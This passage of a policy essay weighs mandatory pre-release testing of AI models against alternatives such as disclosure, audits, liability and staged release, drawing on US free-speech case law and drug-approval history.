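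People also worry that requiring evaluation before release would let China take the lead in AI. But a company can continue its research while it waits, so a 30-day wait would make it lose sales and feedback without setting its technical progress back a full 30 days. Chinese companies face delays as well. Nathan Labenz said on his podcast, after a trip to China, that the authorities there already review models before release and have held some up.

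A gate leaves research alone, which is also a serious objection to it. Mowshowitz considers delaying public releases the wrong way to slow AI down, because companies could keep developing and using better models internally. Mowshowitz would prefer limits on training and on the computing power that companies can devote to unreleased models. This objection is strong against a gate meant to control the pace of AI, but weaker against one meant to keep weapons advice from the public.

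Regulators would have to keep adjusting a testing requirement as open models improved. The European chapter similarly adjusts its security rules, and does not require a developer to protect the weights of a model that is less capable than one anybody can download. By the same principle, a regulator could drop a hacking test that the best open model already passes, but developers could then use one another's releases to lower the standard.

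### Prior approval and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before publishing. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film licensing system. It held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court to block a film, and carry the burden of proof there. If a court treated an AI model as speech, a law that barred the model's release until an agency approved it would raise the same questions.

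Courts have not settled whether a model is speech. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish encryption code without an export licence, and held that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on speech. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case but never gave a final answer. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against publishing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not what it expressed. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, declined at an early stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

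These cases suggest that the purpose of the test would matter a great deal. Blocking a release because the model could break into a hospital's network would look like regulating a dangerous tool, but blocking it because the model flattered its users or gave unbalanced answers about elections would look much more like licensing speech. Published weights are probably the hardest case, since a developer who posts them is publishing a file, as Bernstein wanted to do.

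Anthropic's draft bill is closer to the *Freedman* rules than an automatic hold would be, because the government would have to go to a judge and prove its case. But this safeguard works against the main purpose of a gate, since the release would go ahead unless somebody acted in time.

### A pass that reassures too much

A weak test could do harm if people became less careful with models that passed it. Even strong tests miss a lot. In Downing's study, companies had tested all 222 drugs on people first, but 71 (32%) later had a safety problem serious enough for a withdrawal, a prominent new warning or a public notice. Only three were withdrawn, so most of the problems called for better warnings rather than a ban.

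Approval can also slow the response to new evidence. In a large trial published in 2000, 0.4% of Vioxx patients had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking another painkiller. Some researchers thought the other drug might be protecting the heart, and Vioxx stayed on sale for almost four more years. An AI regulator could avoid some of this delay by making approval expire unless the developer submitted new results.

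Mowshowitz thinks some misleading test results would soon be exposed. If a company reported that a dishonest model was honest, users would find out within about two days. By contrast, a bond with an inflated rating usually gets repaid, so nobody learns that the rating was wrong. Users would notice a dishonest chatbot quickly, but they would be much slower to notice that a model could help design a virus. For dangers like that, a bad test might go undiscovered until someone used the model to do harm.

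The law also has to decide whether a pass protects the developer from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of a medical device blocked many state-law claims against its maker, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it let a patient sue over the warnings on an approved drug. If passing gave developers immunity, they would have less reason to look for problems the official tests missed. The *Wyeth* approach seems clearly better for AI because AI tests are much less mature than drug tests.

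A review that cannot block a release gives even less assurance. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argued that review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight and that industry should not help design the process. It called for independent institutes, with their own funding and computing power, to test models before and after release and publish the results.

### Rules short of a ban

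Five other kinds of rule could do some of the same work.

| Rule | Objections it mostly avoids | Objections that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Delay, political misuse | Free speech in part, false assurance |
| Regular audits | Delay, political misuse | Cost to small companies, false assurance |
| Liability after harm | Delay, political misuse, prior approval, false assurance | Foreign and open models |
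| Staged release | Most of the delay | Open models, false assurance about misuse |
| Gate above a capability threshold | Delay for most models, cost to small companies | Political misuse, free speech, foreign models, false assurance |

Disclosure is the easiest requirement to defend while so much remains uncertain. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi, Scott Singer and others, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may expose society to serious harm. California's approach lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them produce evidence, which officials can check and use to write better laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

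Disclosure rules can still be challenged on free-speech grounds. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they treated categories such as hate speech. Reports on hacking tests are more factual and less political, so they would probably do better in court. The larger weakness is that disclosure helps only if somebody can act on it. A customer can read a report and choose another supplier, but a stranger whom the model might harm can't do anything with it.

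Auditors check whether the reports are true. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful. An Illinois audit could reveal that a company had skipped tests it promised to run. But a company with a lenient framework could pass every year, and the audit would come long after most releases.

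Liability rules let developers decide how to prevent harm. Mowshowitz would hold developers strictly liable (that is, without proof of carelessness) when an AI does something that would be a crime if a person did it with criminal intent. Mowshowitz fears that a law dictating how companies train models would go out of date and be hard to repeal. The threat of a lawsuit also covers dangers that no official test includes, and it applies to models used inside the company as well as those on sale.

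Liability works badly for very large disasters. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its victims can recover at most a tenth, and the company has little reason to worry about the rest. It may also be impossible to prove that a particular model helped an attacker, especially if the attacker ran a downloaded copy. Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem. American nuclear plants must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. Insurers might then demand tests before a release.

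Staged release gives most users the model within weeks and exposes fewer of them to ordinary faults, though it reveals little about misuse. A developer who releases weights to a small group also can't be sure that the weights will stay within that group.

The law could require approval only for models above a capability threshold, the few that could do the most harm. Other releases would be subject to disclosure and liability rules, so a small company or a minor update would not have to wait. The objections about politics, speech and weak tests would remain, but they would apply to far fewer releases. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were considering a similar combination in September, with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

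How many releases such a gate would block depends on its threshold. Anthropic's draft uses about the same scale of harm as California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no disclosed incident has yet caused that much harm. This does not show that the threshold is too high, because a gate is meant to prevent the harm. But officials would have no past disasters to compare a new model with, and a judge might be reluctant to block a release on test scores alone. A threshold based on measured abilities, such as completing a full simulated attack on a company's network without help, would be easier to apply, though it would sometimes block a model that would have done no harm.
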